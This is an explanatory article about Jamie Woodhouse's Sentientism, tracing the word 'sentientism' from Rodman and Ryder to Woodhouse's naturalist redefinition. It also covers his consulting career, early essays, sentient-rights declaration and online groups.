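# Jamie Woodhouse and the founding of the Sentientism network

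## What did "sentientism" mean before Woodhouse, and what did Woodhouse add?

Jamie Woodhouse is a British former management consultant who promotes Sentientism, a worldview he sums up as "evidence, reason and compassion for all sentient beings". The project consists of a website, a podcast, a YouTube channel and several online forums, and Woodhouse invites anyone interested to join the forums, whether or not they hold the view. Philosophers had used the word "sentientism" since the 1970s, before Woodhouse adopted it, at first mostly as a criticism. They meant only the ethical half of what Woodhouse means by it.

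### The terms

Sentience is the capacity to have experiences, especially to suffer or to flourish. The philosopher Lee (2022) notes in *Speciesism and Sentientism* that some writers use the word only for the capacity for pleasure and pain, while Lee's own "sentientism" concerns consciousness in general. In the FAQ on the Sentientism website, Woodhouse also uses the word broadly, counting any being that has experiences as sentient, even if it cannot plan ahead or think creatively.

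Giving a being moral consideration means counting its interests for their own sake when deciding what to do. For example, someone gives a dog moral consideration by bringing it in from the cold to spare it suffering, but not if they do so only to avoid a vet's bill. Sentiocentrism is the view that all and only sentient beings deserve moral consideration, and philosophers usually use "sentientism" to mean the same thing. Anthropocentrism, by contrast, treats human beings as the centre, or the limit, of moral concern.

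Secular humanism is a non-religious worldview that combines reliance on reason and evidence with concern for human welfare. Humanists generally also accept naturalism, a term with several meanings in philosophy. Woodhouse uses it to mean a way of forming beliefs. In Clearer Thinking's *Evidence, reason, and compassion for all sentient beings* (2022), a podcast interview with Spencer Greenberg, he defined it as "the use of evidence and reason to form provisional and probabilistic beliefs". A naturalist in this sense holds beliefs with less than certainty and gives them up when the evidence turns against them. The alternatives he has in mind are faith, revelation and fixed dogma. Greenberg complained that the word lumps too many things together, a complaint with some force in the case of religious experience.

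### The view and the word before Woodhouse

The ethical view is much older than its name. In a footnote to *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789), the English utilitarian Jeremy Bentham asked what could justify leaving an animal to the whims of a tormentor. Bentham wrote that the French had already discovered that black skin was no reason to abandon a human being in that way. Bentham also rejected reason and speech as tests, because a grown horse or dog is more rational and better company than a month-old infant, so any such test that included the infant would have to include the horse. Bentham's own test was "Can they suffer?" By 1899 the American philosopher J. Howard Moore had a name for universal consideration of sentient beings, "zoocentricism", though Moore thought humanity was not yet ready for it.

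In *Animal Liberation* (1975), the Australian philosopher Peter Singer recast Bentham's point as an argument about interests. A mouse has an interest in not being kicked along the road because it will suffer, while a stone has no such interest because nothing anyone does can affect its welfare. He concluded that a being has interests only if it can suffer or experience enjoyment, and that similar interests deserve equal weight whatever the species.

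The word appears in the same decade, and the earliest use found so far has little to do with animals. Woodhouse, who credits Josh Milburn with helping to find the references, traces it in the FAQ to a 1975 paper by Joseph L. Lewis against *Roe v. Wade*, the US Supreme Court's abortion ruling. Lewis argued that membership of *Homo sapiens* should count regardless of sentience, and used "intelligent sentientism" for a possible extension of that principle to other intelligent life, such as genetically engineered humans. Woodhouse describes this only as the first formal use he knows of, and Sentientism's *Richard Ryder*, a profile on the same website, still dates the first use to 1977.

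That year, the American political theorist John Rodman published "The Liberation of Nature?" in the journal *Inquiry*. Rodman argued that Singer had expanded the moral horizon just far enough to take in most animals, leaving the rest of nature "in a state of thinghood", a stock of resources for "an elite of sentient beings". Later writers remember Rodman's phrase for this: "Homocentrist rationalism has widened out into a kind of zoöcentrist sentientism." (Some quotations of it have "zoöcentric".) He meant that Singer, like human-centred ethics, still divided what has worth from what is merely useful, and had only moved the dividing line. Spitz and Trudinger, in *Emphasizing Environmental Social Management Monitoring*, quote Rodman on the intuition behind this. Standing in a clear-cut forest or a dammed canyon was enough to make him uneasy with any assumption implying that sentient animals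 are the only things whose welfare human action can affect.

The Anglican theologian Andrew Linzey went further in 1980, defining sentientism as an attitude that arbitrarily favours sentient beings over non-sentient ones. Nobody could accept the label under this definition without admitting to being arbitrary. Rodman's phrase appeared in a hostile context, but it is a fair description on its own, and a follower of Singer might have accepted it. Both men were describing a position held by other people.

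Woodhouse calls Rodman's use of "sentientism" derogatory, but he accepts most of what Rodman meant by the word. He grants in the FAQ that a sentience-based morality discriminates against things that are not sentient, "but for good reason!" In *Sentientism interview with Jamie Woodhouse*, he told Park (2023), the editor of the *Freethinker* magazine, that trees, rivers and rocks matter to him because of their effect on sentient beings. He said they have no intrinsic worth, which is the consequence Rodman objected to.

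Between Rodman and Woodhouse, the word gained supporters. The most important was Richard Ryder, the British psychologist who coined "speciesism" in 1970 as a name for prejudice in favour of one's own species. He used the word in the title of a paper, *Souls and Sentientism* (Ryder, 1991), and two years later defined it approvingly in a short chapter, *Sentientism* (Ryder, 1993): "sentiency, in whatever host it arises, should guide our morality". The chapter appeared in *The Great Ape Project*, a collection that Singer edited with Paola Cavalieri, and its argument starts from chimpanzees, which show basically the same neural, behavioural and biochemical signs of pain as humans. Ryder argues that people often refrain from hurting one another because they recognise, through empathy, that others feel pain too, and that this empathy has already spread from family and tribe to foreigners and people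 of other religions. He saw no reason for it to stop at other species.

By the end of the decade the term was common enough to be used as a keyword, as it was for Jamieson's (1998) *Animal Liberation is an Environmental Ethic*. The article argues that the theory of value behind animal liberation is consistent with strong environmental commitments. *Minding Nature*, MacClellan's (2012) doctoral dissertation, defends the same ethical view under the name "sentiocentrism" and replies to critics in Rodman's line. MacClellan argues that these critics assume a sentience-based ethic must either treat pleasure as the only good or require us to bring about as much good as possible. If the ethic drops either assumption, for example by valuing the freedom of wild animals or by limiting from the outset what we owe them, it can support the main goals of environmentalism.

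Some philosophers continued to use the term critically. Lee quotes the American philosopher Shelly Kagan, who in 2016 called Singer "a sentientist" to turn Singer's own argument against him. If favouring humans is mere prejudice, Kagan asked, why is favouring the sentient any better? Lee replies that speciesism gives the interests of humans more weight than the equal interests of other animals, and some other animals clearly do have interests. No non-conscious thing clearly has any, so a sentientist who ignores a rock has not discounted an interest and can't be accused of treating equal interests unequally. Rodman is unlikely to have agreed that a forest has no welfare, so the reply works best against people who already accept Singer's account of interests.

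Lee also remarks in passing that "sentientism" is a philosophical term "that was just invented". The term was already more than forty years old in 2022, and Lee's mistake suggests how little known it still was, even to a philosopher writing about it.

### Woodhouse's two-part definition

Neither Ryder's definition nor Lee's covers beliefs about gods or the origin of the universe. In the FAQ, Woodhouse proposes to "re-cast" the word so that it does. Sentientism would ask people to use evidence and reason in every domain, whereas the older writers had mostly applied them to deciding which beings are sentient and which deserve consideration. It would also serve as a neutral platform that requires naturalism and sentiocentrism but leaves other philosophical questions open. "Sentiocentrism" would still refer to the ethical view alone. In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum signed "Jamie",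 he called Sentientism "a combination of naturalism and sentiocentrism" and said he included naturalism because unfounded or supernatural beliefs shape the ethics of most people on the planet.

Woodhouse's definition has two conditions where Ryder's has one, so fewer people meet it. A devout woman might eat no animals and weigh a hen's interests for the hen's own sake because she believes, on the authority of scripture, that God made every creature that can suffer and commands her to spare them. She is a sentientist by Ryder's definition, since sentience guides her morality. By Woodhouse's, she is sentiocentric but not a sentientist, because her conviction rests on revelation. Woodhouse welcomes her compassion, and the FAQ refers readers to the Animal Interfaith Alliance for real examples of people like her, but he regards faith as a weaker basis for ethics. An atheist who always follows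 the evidence but cares only about human beings fails the other condition, so he is not a sentientist by either definition.

A harder case is the believer who claims to have reached God through evidence. On the podcast, Greenberg asked Woodhouse about someone who hears a voice while praying. Woodhouse agreed that the experience is real and counts as evidence, but said he would still give the believer's conclusion a very low probability because what we know of the human brain offers a better explanation. It is less clear whether someone who holds that belief can be a Sentientist. The FAQ makes commitment to evidence and reason the test, and acknowledges that some religious people form their beliefs naturalistically. On the home page, however, Woodhouse writes that sentientists "don't hold supernatural beliefs". That is a rule about conclusions rather than method, so it excludes a careful reasoner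 who ends up a theist, even though that person meets the FAQ's test.

Woodhouse plays down the novelty of requiring naturalism. He says in the FAQ that Singer, Ryder and the British writer Brigid Brophy presented their ethics as naturalistic from the start, and that others in animal ethics took naturalism for granted and so used "sentientism" and "sentiocentrism" interchangeably. Ryder's 1993 chapter partly supports this, since it argues from Darwin, genetics and the psychology of empathy without appealing to anything supernatural. But a Christian could accept Ryder's definition as it stands, though not Woodhouse's. Woodhouse turned an unstated assumption into a condition of membership, which is a real change even if few of the philosophers concerned would have objected to the assumption.

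### What the definition leaves open

Woodhouse leaves the question of which beings are sentient to science, and treats its answers as matters of probability. He says current science gives high confidence that rocks, plants and a few very simple animals, such as sea sponges, are not sentient. Insects are less certain. He told Park that the more social species are thought to be sentient and the simplest may not be. When a being's sentience is in doubt, many sentientists give it the benefit of the doubt. The definition also covers artificial or alien beings, if any prove sentient.

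Woodhouse also does not require that all sentient beings count equally. Some sentientists hold that they do, arguing that a simple creature's pain may be just as visceral to it as ours is to us, and that humans can at least understand their pain, medicate it or distract themselves. Others scale moral consideration to a being's estimated degree of sentience or to the kinds of interests it has, a position philosophers call gradualist sentientism. In his FAQ, Woodhouse raises the old puzzle of whether to save a chicken or a human from a burning building and leaves the answer to the reader's ethical theory. He showed his own leanings when Park asked whether killing a cow is as bad as killing a baby. He would not say that it is, but he called both bad and needless.

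Woodhouse's Sentientism also leaves the choice of ethical theory open. A utilitarian can be a Sentientist by adding up suffering and flourishing, and a believer in rights can be one by setting limits on what anyone may do to a sentient being. According to the FAQ, virtue ethics and the ethics of care are also compatible with Sentientism. This makes Woodhouse's version more permissive about ethical theory than its predecessors. Singer's is explicitly utilitarian, and Ryder went on to develop "painism", which gives pain more moral weight than pleasure.

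Sentientism still sets a minimum requirement for any ethical theory. The theory must give every sentient being enough consideration that nobody needlessly exploits, harms or kills it, so a theory that disregards some group of sentient beings does not qualify. How much this requires in practice depends heavily on what counts as "needlessly". Woodhouse thinks the requirement implies veganism, and told Park that people who call themselves sentientists and disagree are mistaken. He also conceded that Sentientism "is not a complete ethical system", which seems right, since two people can accept the whole definition and still disagree about how to treat a mosquito.

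### Three things to found

Park introduces Woodhouse as a consultant who came upon the idea of sentientism and ended up "founding a new ethical system". That phrase could refer to coining the word, originating the ethical view or starting the public project, and Woodhouse's claim to each is very different.

Woodhouse did not coin the word "sentientism" and doesn't claim to have. In his FAQ, he credits Lewis, Rodman and Ryder. *A New Dimension for Humanism?*, an article he wrote with Amy Halpern-Laff for The Humanist, urges humanists to widen their concern beyond people and credits Ryder and Singer with developing the term in the 1970s. That is generous to Singer, because Rodman was using the term to attack him.

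The ethical view behind sentientism goes back at least to Bentham, and Woodhouse traces its roots to ancient African, Asian and Greek thought. His contribution was to explicitly redefine "sentientism" so that it refers only to that view combined with naturalism.

Before Woodhouse's public project, "sentientism" was a term in journals and dissertations. The Irish atheist campaigner Michael Nugent came to it as something a person could adopt, and his *Why I am a Sentientist* (2021) describes a worldview "promoted by Jamie Woodhouse and others". "Promoted" is more exact than "founded", and an author's note in The Humanist's *Jamie Woodhouse and Amy Halpern-Laff* similarly says that he "is working to develop" Sentientism as a philosophy and a global movement. Woodhouse started the website, the groups and the interviews, but these are not an organisation in the usual sense. By his own account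 to Park, the movement has "no governance, no money, no membership".

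## How did a management consultant come to Sentientism?

Most of what is known about Woodhouse's life before the project comes from interviews he has given since 2021, so it relies on his own memory, sometimes of events decades earlier. The accounts are consistent in outline. He was born in 1971 and studied business at Aston University in Birmingham. Park describes his upbringing as broadly Anglican, though the religion seems to have been mild. In the show notes for *Sentientism with Jamie Woodhouse*, a 2022 episode of her podcast The Animal Turn, Hirtenfelder quotes him as having believed it all "by default", without much effect on how he lived.

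Woodhouse became an atheist in his teens. According to Hirtenfelder's notes, his reason was ethical problems with religion, which is a little surprising because he now asks people to judge beliefs by the evidence. In the Clearer Thinking interview, Greenberg said that some people stop believing in God after a bad experience, which does little to show that God doesn't exist. Woodhouse called that fair and added that many atheists hold unfounded beliefs about other things.

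Atheism did not hold Woodhouse's interest for long. He told Joel McKinnon, host of the Seldon Crisis podcast, that atheism answers only one question, whether God exists. An atheist can still be wrong about everything else, and atheism gives no guidance on how to live. Humanism offered him help with what else to believe and how to live.

He became a vegetarian at about 25, around 1996. He told Park that humanism's focus on our own species had "always concerned" him. Hirtenfelder's notes suggest a more gradual change. He had some sense of animal exploitation as a child, but it took decades to lead to anything, and the vegetarianism of someone close to him showed him how narrow humanism's moral scope was. Both accounts may be true, though "always" may partly reflect hindsight. He went vegan "about five or six years" before he spoke to Park in spring 2023, so in roughly 2017 or 2018. He was therefore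 vegetarian but not vegan for some twenty years, while working mostly as a consultant.

### The argument from sentience

Becoming vegan, he told Park, made him "have another look at humanism". The reasoning he gave Park and McKinnon can be set out in five steps:

1. If needless harm to animals is a reason to give up meat, it is also a reason to give up eggs and dairy products, as long as producing them harms animals too.
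2. Other humans matter morally because they can suffer and flourish and want to live. Sharing a species with them is not the reason.
3. Any other being with those capacities matters for the same reason.
4. The evidence shows that many other animals have them.
5. A consistent humanist therefore has to care about those animals as well, and humanism's focus on humans needs revising.

The move from vegetarianism to veganism depends on facts about farming. A cow gives milk only after calving, and dairy farms generally send the male calves, and eventually the cow, to slaughter. Someone who believed that hens and cows on good farms come to no harm could accept Woodhouse's ethics and still eat eggs and dairy. Hirtenfelder raised a similar point with him, suggesting that dairy farmers might say that they love their cows, that milking them is compassionate, and that they too are sentientists. He answered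 that anyone can claim a worldview, but that the claim counts only if their beliefs rest on evidence and their compassion is genuine. He attributes the belief that animal farming is humane more to a failure to look at the evidence than to a failure to care.

Park also offered the defence that many farmed animals exist only because people bred them. Woodhouse replied that the same reasoning would permit farming toddlers. The reply persuades only someone who already thinks a cow's interests count roughly as a toddler's do, so it depends on the rest of the argument.

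Woodhouse used McKinnon as his example for the second step. He cares about McKinnon because he is fairly sure that McKinnon has experiences like his own and dislikes the bad ones, not because they share DNA. He said species looks like an arbitrary in-group, and compared caring only about one's own species to caring only about people of one's own race or gender.

He acknowledged to McKinnon that the argument applies to other animals only with the help of science. Someone who sincerely believed that only humans feel pain could be a sentientist and care only about humans. He thinks nobody who follows the evidence can keep that belief. In Humanism Now's *Jamie Woodhouse on Sentientism plus Humanist Approaches to Asylum Policy*, a 2023 podcast episode from the Central London Humanists, he said he relies on evidence about how animals respond to painful stimuli and anaesthetics, how their nervous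 systems process information, and the evolutionary history they share with us.

### Where a humanist could object

A humanist's best reply to the argument is to reject its second step. Sentience might be necessary for mattering morally but not sufficient. Perhaps humans matter because they can reason about right and wrong, or because they can return the consideration they receive. Park pointed out that other animals do not show us the compassion Woodhouse wants us to show them. Woodhouse replied that compassion has to come first, because a being left outside our moral scope can be tortured or killed "with impunity", and that there is no good reason to leave out any being that can suffer.

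Bentham's point about infants answers this objection better, since newborn babies can't reason about morality or reciprocate either. Woodhouse mentioned babies on Humanism Now, but to illustrate the simplest kind of sentience.

A humanist who thinks that being human matters in itself can easily include babies. Woodhouse's only argument against this view is the comparison with race and gender, and the humanist can reply that species differ in ways that races do not. That is true, but people usually have in mind differences in abilities such as language and foresight, which some humans lack. If the humanist relies on species membership alone, it is hard to see why it matters. Woodhouse's comparison doesn't refute this view, but it does show that the view needs a defence.

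Woodhouse sometimes treats the matter as nearly settled by definition. In *The Philosophy of Sentientism* (2021), an interview on a data science podcast, he asked, if morality is about suffering and well-being, "why not have a moral circle that includes all beings capable of suffering?" Two years later, on Humanism Now, he said he struggled to find good challenges to the core of Sentientism because it seemed to him "almost tautological". He defines morality as the choice to care about others, meaning beings with experiences and interests of their own. The conclusion follows from those definitions, but a humanist who defines morality as, say, a set of terms on which human beings can live together has no reason to accept them. Woodhouse partly saw the problem, adding that he may have become "trapped in my own worldview".

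Woodhouse largely agrees that humanists can accept that animals matter without revising humanism. He told McKinnon that the "human" in humanism means that people can work out how to be good without the supernatural, not that only humans count. He objects to what humanists and their organisations do, since their campaigns concern discrimination, religious privilege, secular government and human rights rather than animals. He also said that humanism could close this gap from within. James Hodgson, the host of Humanism Now, thought it had begun to, since the latest version of the Amsterdam Declaration, the international humanist movement's statement of principles, refers to sentience and animals.

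If humanism can close the gap itself, the argument from sentience gives humanists a reason to change their priorities, but not to adopt a new name. It also doesn't establish how far those priorities should change. Woodhouse allows that sentient beings may count unequally, so a humanist could accept that hens matter and still spend nearly all their time on human rights. But Woodhouse thinks that humanist would have to stop eating hens.

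The Humanism Now panel discussed the interview afterwards, and nobody disputed the argument itself. Audrey Simmons of the Association of Black Humanists was open to veganism but thought Woodhouse was asking for whole economies and ways of life to change, which would take generations. Another panellist had been moving towards veganism for a couple of years and found it very demanding. These reactions fit Woodhouse's remark in the interview that most objections concern the consequences of Sentientism rather than its principles, although a humanist podcast that had invited him was likely to be sympathetic.

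### Leaving the consulting career

The fullest account of Woodhouse's career change is the biography published with *Sentientism ft. Jamie Woodhouse* (2021), an episode of the American animal rights podcast Our Hen House. According to this biography, he had spent 23 years in management consulting when he left in 2017, and he did so to focus on developing sentientism as a "potentially unifying, baseline ethical philosophy". He would therefore have started that career in about 1994, at 22 or 23, a plausible age for a business graduate. Neither this biography nor the others name an employer.

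The differing lengths are easy to reconcile. Clearer Thinking's "quarter century in the corporate world" may be 23 years rounded up, or it may include corporate jobs outside consulting, since Woodhouse told Park that he had worked "mostly as a consultant". Hodgson's "more than 20 years" is consistent with both explanations.

Park's introduction says that Woodhouse was working in management consultancy when he came upon the idea of sentientism and set up a website. If he found the idea before he left in 2017, Park's account agrees with Our Hen House, at least about the idea. Park's account could also be true if he found it later, because he continued consulting independently and was still doing some in 2023.

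The motive is harder to reconcile with the dates. Woodhouse says that veganism prompted his second look at humanism, and he dates his veganism to about 2017 or 2018. If Sentientism came out of that second look, he would have had to become vegan, rethink humanism, settle on the idea and leave his job, all by the end of 2017. That is possible but tight if he became vegan in 2017, and impossible if he did so in 2018. Hirtenfelder's notes also describe sentientism as having "squeezed around the edges" of Woodhouse's projects before it became central to them. Most likely, he left in 2017 to do a mixture of work, and the 2021 biography presents what that work later became as his reason for leaving. He could equally be misremembering when he became vegan by a year or two.

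The sources found so far don't record when or where Woodhouse first met the word "sentientism". He knew it by October 2018, when the online magazine Areo published his article on the subject. Hirtenfelder's notes mention only that questions about moral scope led him to "picking up the concept of sentientism", which suggests that he found it ready-made. In an undated comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, Woodhouse called sentientism "a modern re-casting" of Singer's and Ryder's philosophy. Ryder had used the word in his titles, so a reasonable guess is that Woodhouse got it from him. In another comment, Woodhouse wrote that for some people the term names a philosophy they already held, roughly humanism plus veganism, which by his own account describes him fairly well.

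### The work after 2017

Woodhouse told Park that he now worked mainly on a "portfolio" of charitable, non-profit and open data projects. OpenGlobalRights' undated profile, *Jamie Woodhouse*, lists effective altruism, open data, politics and sentientism, and calls him a student as well as a consultant and campaigner. He also coached, and gave talks in schools as a humanist.

On the Effective Altruism Forum, Woodhouse recommended Missing Maps, an open data project in which online volunteers use donated satellite images to make open maps of places that lack them. Local groups improve the maps with their knowledge of the area and use them in disaster response and in longer-term work on poverty, health and human rights. Woodhouse called the project one of his favourite ways to volunteer, though he warned that its benefits were indirect and might be hard to measure.

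That warning was aimed at effective altruists, a movement of people who try to work out from evidence how to do the most good. Woodhouse hoped they would take an interest in his philosophy. His forum post *Sentientism* originally asked in its title whether effective altruism needed an underlying philosophy and whether Sentientism could be it. Some readers voted it down. One said that both halves of the question showed a lack of basic understanding of the movement. Another, Aidan, agreed with nearly everything Sentientism claimed but did not want it tied to effective altruism, which he saw as a question and not an ideology. He also thought Sentientism added little to ethics because it leaves most of the important questions open.

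Woodhouse replied that he had never meant it to be comprehensive. He wrote that many effective altruists would find it obvious, but that billions of people act without evidence, reason or broad compassion. He wondered whether bringing large numbers of them up to a simple baseline might do more good than working on the finer points of philosophy. This is a better case for the project than the original title made, though it depends on an untested hope that so many people can be persuaded. In these exchanges he repeatedly called himself an amateur.

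Woodhouse's ethics changed as he worked on Sentientism. He told Humanism Now that he had started out "a bit more utilitarian", thinking mainly in terms of maximising well-being, and had since become determined to leave room for other ethical theories. In an early forum comment that reflects his earlier thinking, he wrote that degrees of sentience should determine how much moral consideration a being gets. In 2023 he still thought sentience came in degrees but disliked attempts to put it on a scale from zero to ten, because experience varies in too many ways.

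By then, he told Park, Sentientism had become "a personal mission". In an article for a British religious education website, Woodhouse (2026) says he is also registered as a nationwide school speaker with RE Hubs, a religious education network. RE Hubs lists him as a speaker for Sentientism, and he offers to run classes, workshops and assemblies and to help shape curriculums.

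## How were the first article, the website and the online groups launched?

Woodhouse published his first article on Sentientism, "Humanism Needs an Upgrade: The Philosophy that Could Save the World", in Areo in October 2018. He calls it his first in *Is Humanism good enough?*, an essay on his Sentientism website. The website also carries the article, with the subtitle changed to "Is Sentientism the philosophy that could save the world?" An essay listed elsewhere as "The philosophy that could save the world" is therefore almost certainly the same article.

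Few of the steps that followed have firm dates. Sentientism's *Resources*, an index of the website's older posts, lists the newest first but gives no dates, and the posts are not in the order they were written. The Areo article is listed above "Is Humanism good enough?", even though that essay refers back to it. Woodhouse evidently added some older pieces to the site well after he wrote them.

### The claims in the Areo article

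Woodhouse opens the article by predicting that a little-known philosophy "will eventually become our predominant way of thinking", partly because adopting it would give people the best chance of solving the world's problems. His examples range from climate change to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people across most kinds of thinking. He proposes that humanism keep its reliance on evidence and reason, and extend moral consideration to every sentient being, including any artificial or alien ones.

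Woodhouse supports the proposal with the argument from sentience, but his case for the prediction is weaker. A philosophy could solve the world's problems if everyone adopted it and still never catch on, so its usefulness is little reason to expect it to spread. He gave a better reason in an online discussion of the article, where he pointed out how far moral attitudes had improved within a few decades and added that "people die and new people learn fast". That makes further change likely, but not necessarily change that leads to Sentientism.

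Woodhouse mostly asserted the "best chance" claim, though he gave it some support in a later OpenGlobalRights article, *From Human rights to sentient rights*. He argued there that ending animal farming would sharply reduce humanity's effect on the climate and free land for trees. But people could give up animal farming to protect the climate without caring about animals. On AI, he wrote that we might come to hope that artificial intelligences adopt sentientist ethics, since an ethic centred on humans is unlikely to persuade a non-human. This is a reason to want AIs to adopt sentientist ethics, but it isn't a method for getting them to.

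### The Center for Inquiry forum

Woodhouse shared the article with humanists himself, posting it as Jamie in a thread called *Humanism needs an upgrade* on the forum of the Center for Inquiry, an American organisation that promotes secularism and science. He wrote that the idea resonated strongly with him and that he was surprised to find so little public discussion of it.

A humanist calling himself Advocatus enjoyed the article but doubted that the time was right for its ideas. He could imagine that in about the 24th century, when *Star Trek* is set, a society might grant rights to all animals that suffer. He had recently met a doe in a park and told her to run, because humans would kill her if they saw her. He also didn't think humanism needed an upgrade yet. He said humanists were already having enough trouble correcting religious people's belief that they worship themselves, and he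 expected it would also be hard to explain that Sentientists don't worship animals.

Woodhouse replied that he would gladly change his tactics, but not the philosophy unless someone had a good argument against it. He added that neither humanism nor Sentientism requires worship, only some compassion. This is a fair answer to whether Sentientism is true, but Advocatus had asked whether an unpopular movement should take on a second unpopular cause, and tactics matter a great deal to that question. The objection was reasonable because Woodhouse's article had called for an upgrade to humanism.

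Advocatus then asked whether Data, the android in *Star Trek*, would count as sentient. Data is intelligent, learns from experience and is obviously self-aware, but he has no emotions and so does not seem to suffer. In one episode his evil twin controls him and makes him torture his best friend. Once he is back to normal, Data recognises that he did wrong and is sorry, but only intellectually.

Jamie thought so, because sentience in its broadest sense is the ability to have subjective experiences. He granted that suffering and flourishing matter more than neutral experience, but would still give neutral experience "some moral worth". This goes further than Singer's view, in which a being that can neither suffer nor enjoy anything has no interests to consider. It also assumes that Data has experiences, which an android's intelligence and self-awareness don't establish.

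Woodhouse also suspected that any sufficiently advanced AI would need positive and negative experiences to operate, which would make a perfectly neutral Data impossible. Advocatus welcomed this as a point about "positive/negative feedback", and recalled that Data misses people he is used to and grows fond of his cat. But feedback is different from feeling, since a thermostat regulates temperature by feedback and few people think it has feelings. Neither man discussed this difference, and Advocatus ended by calling the ability to experience subjectively "a pretty good definition".

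### "Is Humanism good enough?"

Conversations like these led Woodhouse to write "Is Humanism good enough?". It refers to the International Humanist and Ethical Union, which became Humanists International in 2019, so he may have written it within a few months of the Areo article. Its date would not show when the website launched, since he also published on Medium, a blogging platform. The website was probably running by mid-2020, when he seems to have used it to advertise an online talk.

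Woodhouse begins the essay with arguments against his own project. He reports that many humanists already care about animals and that, anecdotally, about 40% of humanists in some countries are vegetarian or vegan. Humanist organisations also mention sentient animals in their definitions. Humanism has a rich heritage and a working international movement, whereas "Sentientism" is a clunky word that might confuse people and split a progressive cause. He writes that these points made him hesitate to put effort into his "rather amateur project".

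He went ahead mainly because of the word "humanism", which he thinks encourages people to focus on one species and gives them an excuse not to act on their concern for other species. He objected to the name less strongly when he spoke to McKinnon on Seldon Crisis, where he accepted that the "human" in humanism need not mean that only humans count.

Woodhouse's evidence is uneven, and the best of it concerns campaigns. He could find only one humanist campaign about animals, which called for stunning before slaughter, and he thought it was motivated as much by opposition to religious exemptions as by concern for the animals. It also implied that slaughter with stunning is acceptable. He similarly complains that two influential humanist books by Steven Pinker, *The Better Angels of Our Nature* and *Enlightenment Now*, hardly mention the suffering that industrial farming causes, although they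 discuss cruelty to animals.

Woodhouse's example from Wikipedia is much less convincing as a symptom of humanism's focus on humans. He proposed adding a passage to the "Criticism" section of the article on humanism, saying that humanist campaigns focus almost entirely on humans and that Sentientism explicitly covers all sentient beings. Someone deleted it almost immediately, but that may have been only because Wikipedia's editors discourage people from writing about their own projects.

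Another early essay on the site compares Sentientism with related philosophies, and a second imagines what would disappear from a sentientist world. In the introduction to the second, Woodhouse defines Sentientism as granting "degrees of moral consideration" to all sentient beings, a phrase he had already used on the Center for Inquiry forum. An older introductory page on the site has only "moral consideration", and his eventual slogan uses "compassion" instead.

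### Sentient rights

The idea of degrees caused the most difficulty when Woodhouse applied it to rights. He rewrote the United Nations' 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights article by article, mostly by replacing "everyone" with "every sentient being", and called the result a thought experiment. His draft was circulating by June 2020, when Watchman Africa, a hostile religious blog, copied it beneath warnings about bestiality. The copy, *Universal Declaration of Sentient Rights* (2020), preserves wording that differs from the text now on his website.

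In the copied draft, beings with human-equivalent sentience or higher are free and equal in dignity and rights, and beings below that level have rights "in accordance with their degree of sentience". Humans are still the standard, even though the document is meant to end the privileges of one species. In the current version, Sentientism's *Universal Declaration of Sentient Rights*, Woodhouse makes all beings "with an equivalent level of sentience" equal to one another and says only that rights "may" vary with sentience and capabilities. However, Article 15 still reserves the right to a nationality for beings with human-level sentience.

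Both versions have a more serious weakness in Article 2, which grants every right in the declaration according to a being's level of sentience. Article 3 gives every sentient being a right to life, but a poultry farmer could accept both articles and argue that a chicken's level is too low to give it much of a right to life. Neither version includes a way to measure levels of sentience, so Woodhouse could not rebut the farmer from the text alone.

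A reader called Max asked Woodhouse on the Effective Altruism Forum whether sentience comes in measurable degrees. Max had read an article by Woodhouse and doubted his claim that science had demonstrated this. The arguments Max knew of were philosophical, and none was strong. Woodhouse answered that nervous systems and behaviour vary in complexity, but he admitted that the intensity of an experience is hard to judge directly and that he was not very confident. Max had the stronger case, because a simpler nervous system might still produce severe pain.

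Some of the adapted rights fit animals badly. For example, Article 24, read literally, gives a working sheepdog paid holidays. Woodhouse expected such objections and listed several himself, asking whether it matters if animals have rights they can't use and whether wild animals need different ones. He also added two articles: a right to refuse to kill or harm another sentient being, and a right to die, with safeguards.

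His treatment of education is more contentious. The 1948 declaration gives parents a prior right to choose the kind of education their children receive. Woodhouse's version limits them to education committed to evidence and reason and to moral consideration for all sentient beings. Article 18 of his draft protects the freedom to teach a religion, so parents could apparently teach their faith to their children but not choose a school that bases its teaching on revelation. The naturalist half of his definition would then restrict what other people may do, and he doesn't list this among his open questions.

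In the OpenGlobalRights article, Woodhouse gave the argument behind the declaration. If people grant rights mainly to reduce suffering and increase flourishing, they have no reason to grant them to something that can't suffer, or to withhold them from something that can. Corporations, plants, rivers and mountains therefore need no rights of their own, although people may have to protect a river for the sake of those who depend on it. The argument depends on this view of what rights are for. Someone who thinks rights exist to protect a person's choices could accept everything Woodhouse says about animal pain and still favour laws against cruelty over animal rights.

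Woodhouse was also more confident about insect sentience in this article than he later became. He wrote that current science indicates that most insects are sentient, but he later told Park only that the more social species are thought to be. On abortion, he wrote that sentience is absent at conception and present in a newborn, and that science can help find when it begins, but that people must still weigh the interests of the mother and the foetus.

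The article ends with the difficulties of extending rights so widely, such as conflicts between rights and the danger of spreading effort too thinly. Woodhouse answers that human rights face the same problems and "yet we persist". That is true, although human rights do not have to cover conflicts between predators and their prey. He credits the political theorist Alasdair Cochrane with coining "sentient rights" and, with Cochrane's permission, took the article's title from one of his papers.

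### The wall and the lists

Visitors to the website could use a form headed "I'm a Sentientist!" to add themselves to a "Wall of Sentientists", with a message and picture or just a first name. The Dutch philosopher Floris van den Berg wrote that "Suffering matters to those who suffer." In Sentientism's *Normalising rationality and compassion*, Woodhouse counted 100 messages and explained that the wall was there because public declarations might make veganism, atheism and similar views seem more normal. Many people see these views as "weird", or worry that their friends and family will.

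The same post announced a page of "Suspected Sentientists", well-known people who seemed to hold the view but had not said so. Typical candidates were ethical vegans who were also atheists or humanists, and anyone could nominate one. The list on the Sentientism website includes the actors Stephen Fry and Thandiwe Newton, the novelist and philosopher Rebecca Goldstein, and the poet Percy Bysshe Shelley, who died in 1822. Goldstein's entry cites a podcast and a Twitter conversation in which she discussed her views. The evidence for Fry is thin, since his entry describes him as "vegetarian or maybe more recently, vegan" and Woodhouse says sentientism requires veganism.

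Nominees who did not meet both halves of the definition, such as the physicist Sean Carroll, went on a separate list of "nearly" sentientists. In Sentientism's *We are Sentientists*, Woodhouse invited them to correct him and join the wall. He also built the website's FAQ around questions that members of his Facebook group had suggested.

### The first online groups

Woodhouse did not record when he opened the Facebook group. By June 2020 he was thanking "our Sentientism community" for help with the rights declaration, so at least one group existed by then. When he wrote the OpenGlobalRights article, he listed two Facebook groups, one public and one private, and others on Twitter, Reddit, GoodReads, LinkedIn and Instagram. He had also opened a community on Letter.wiki, a site for public exchanges of letters.

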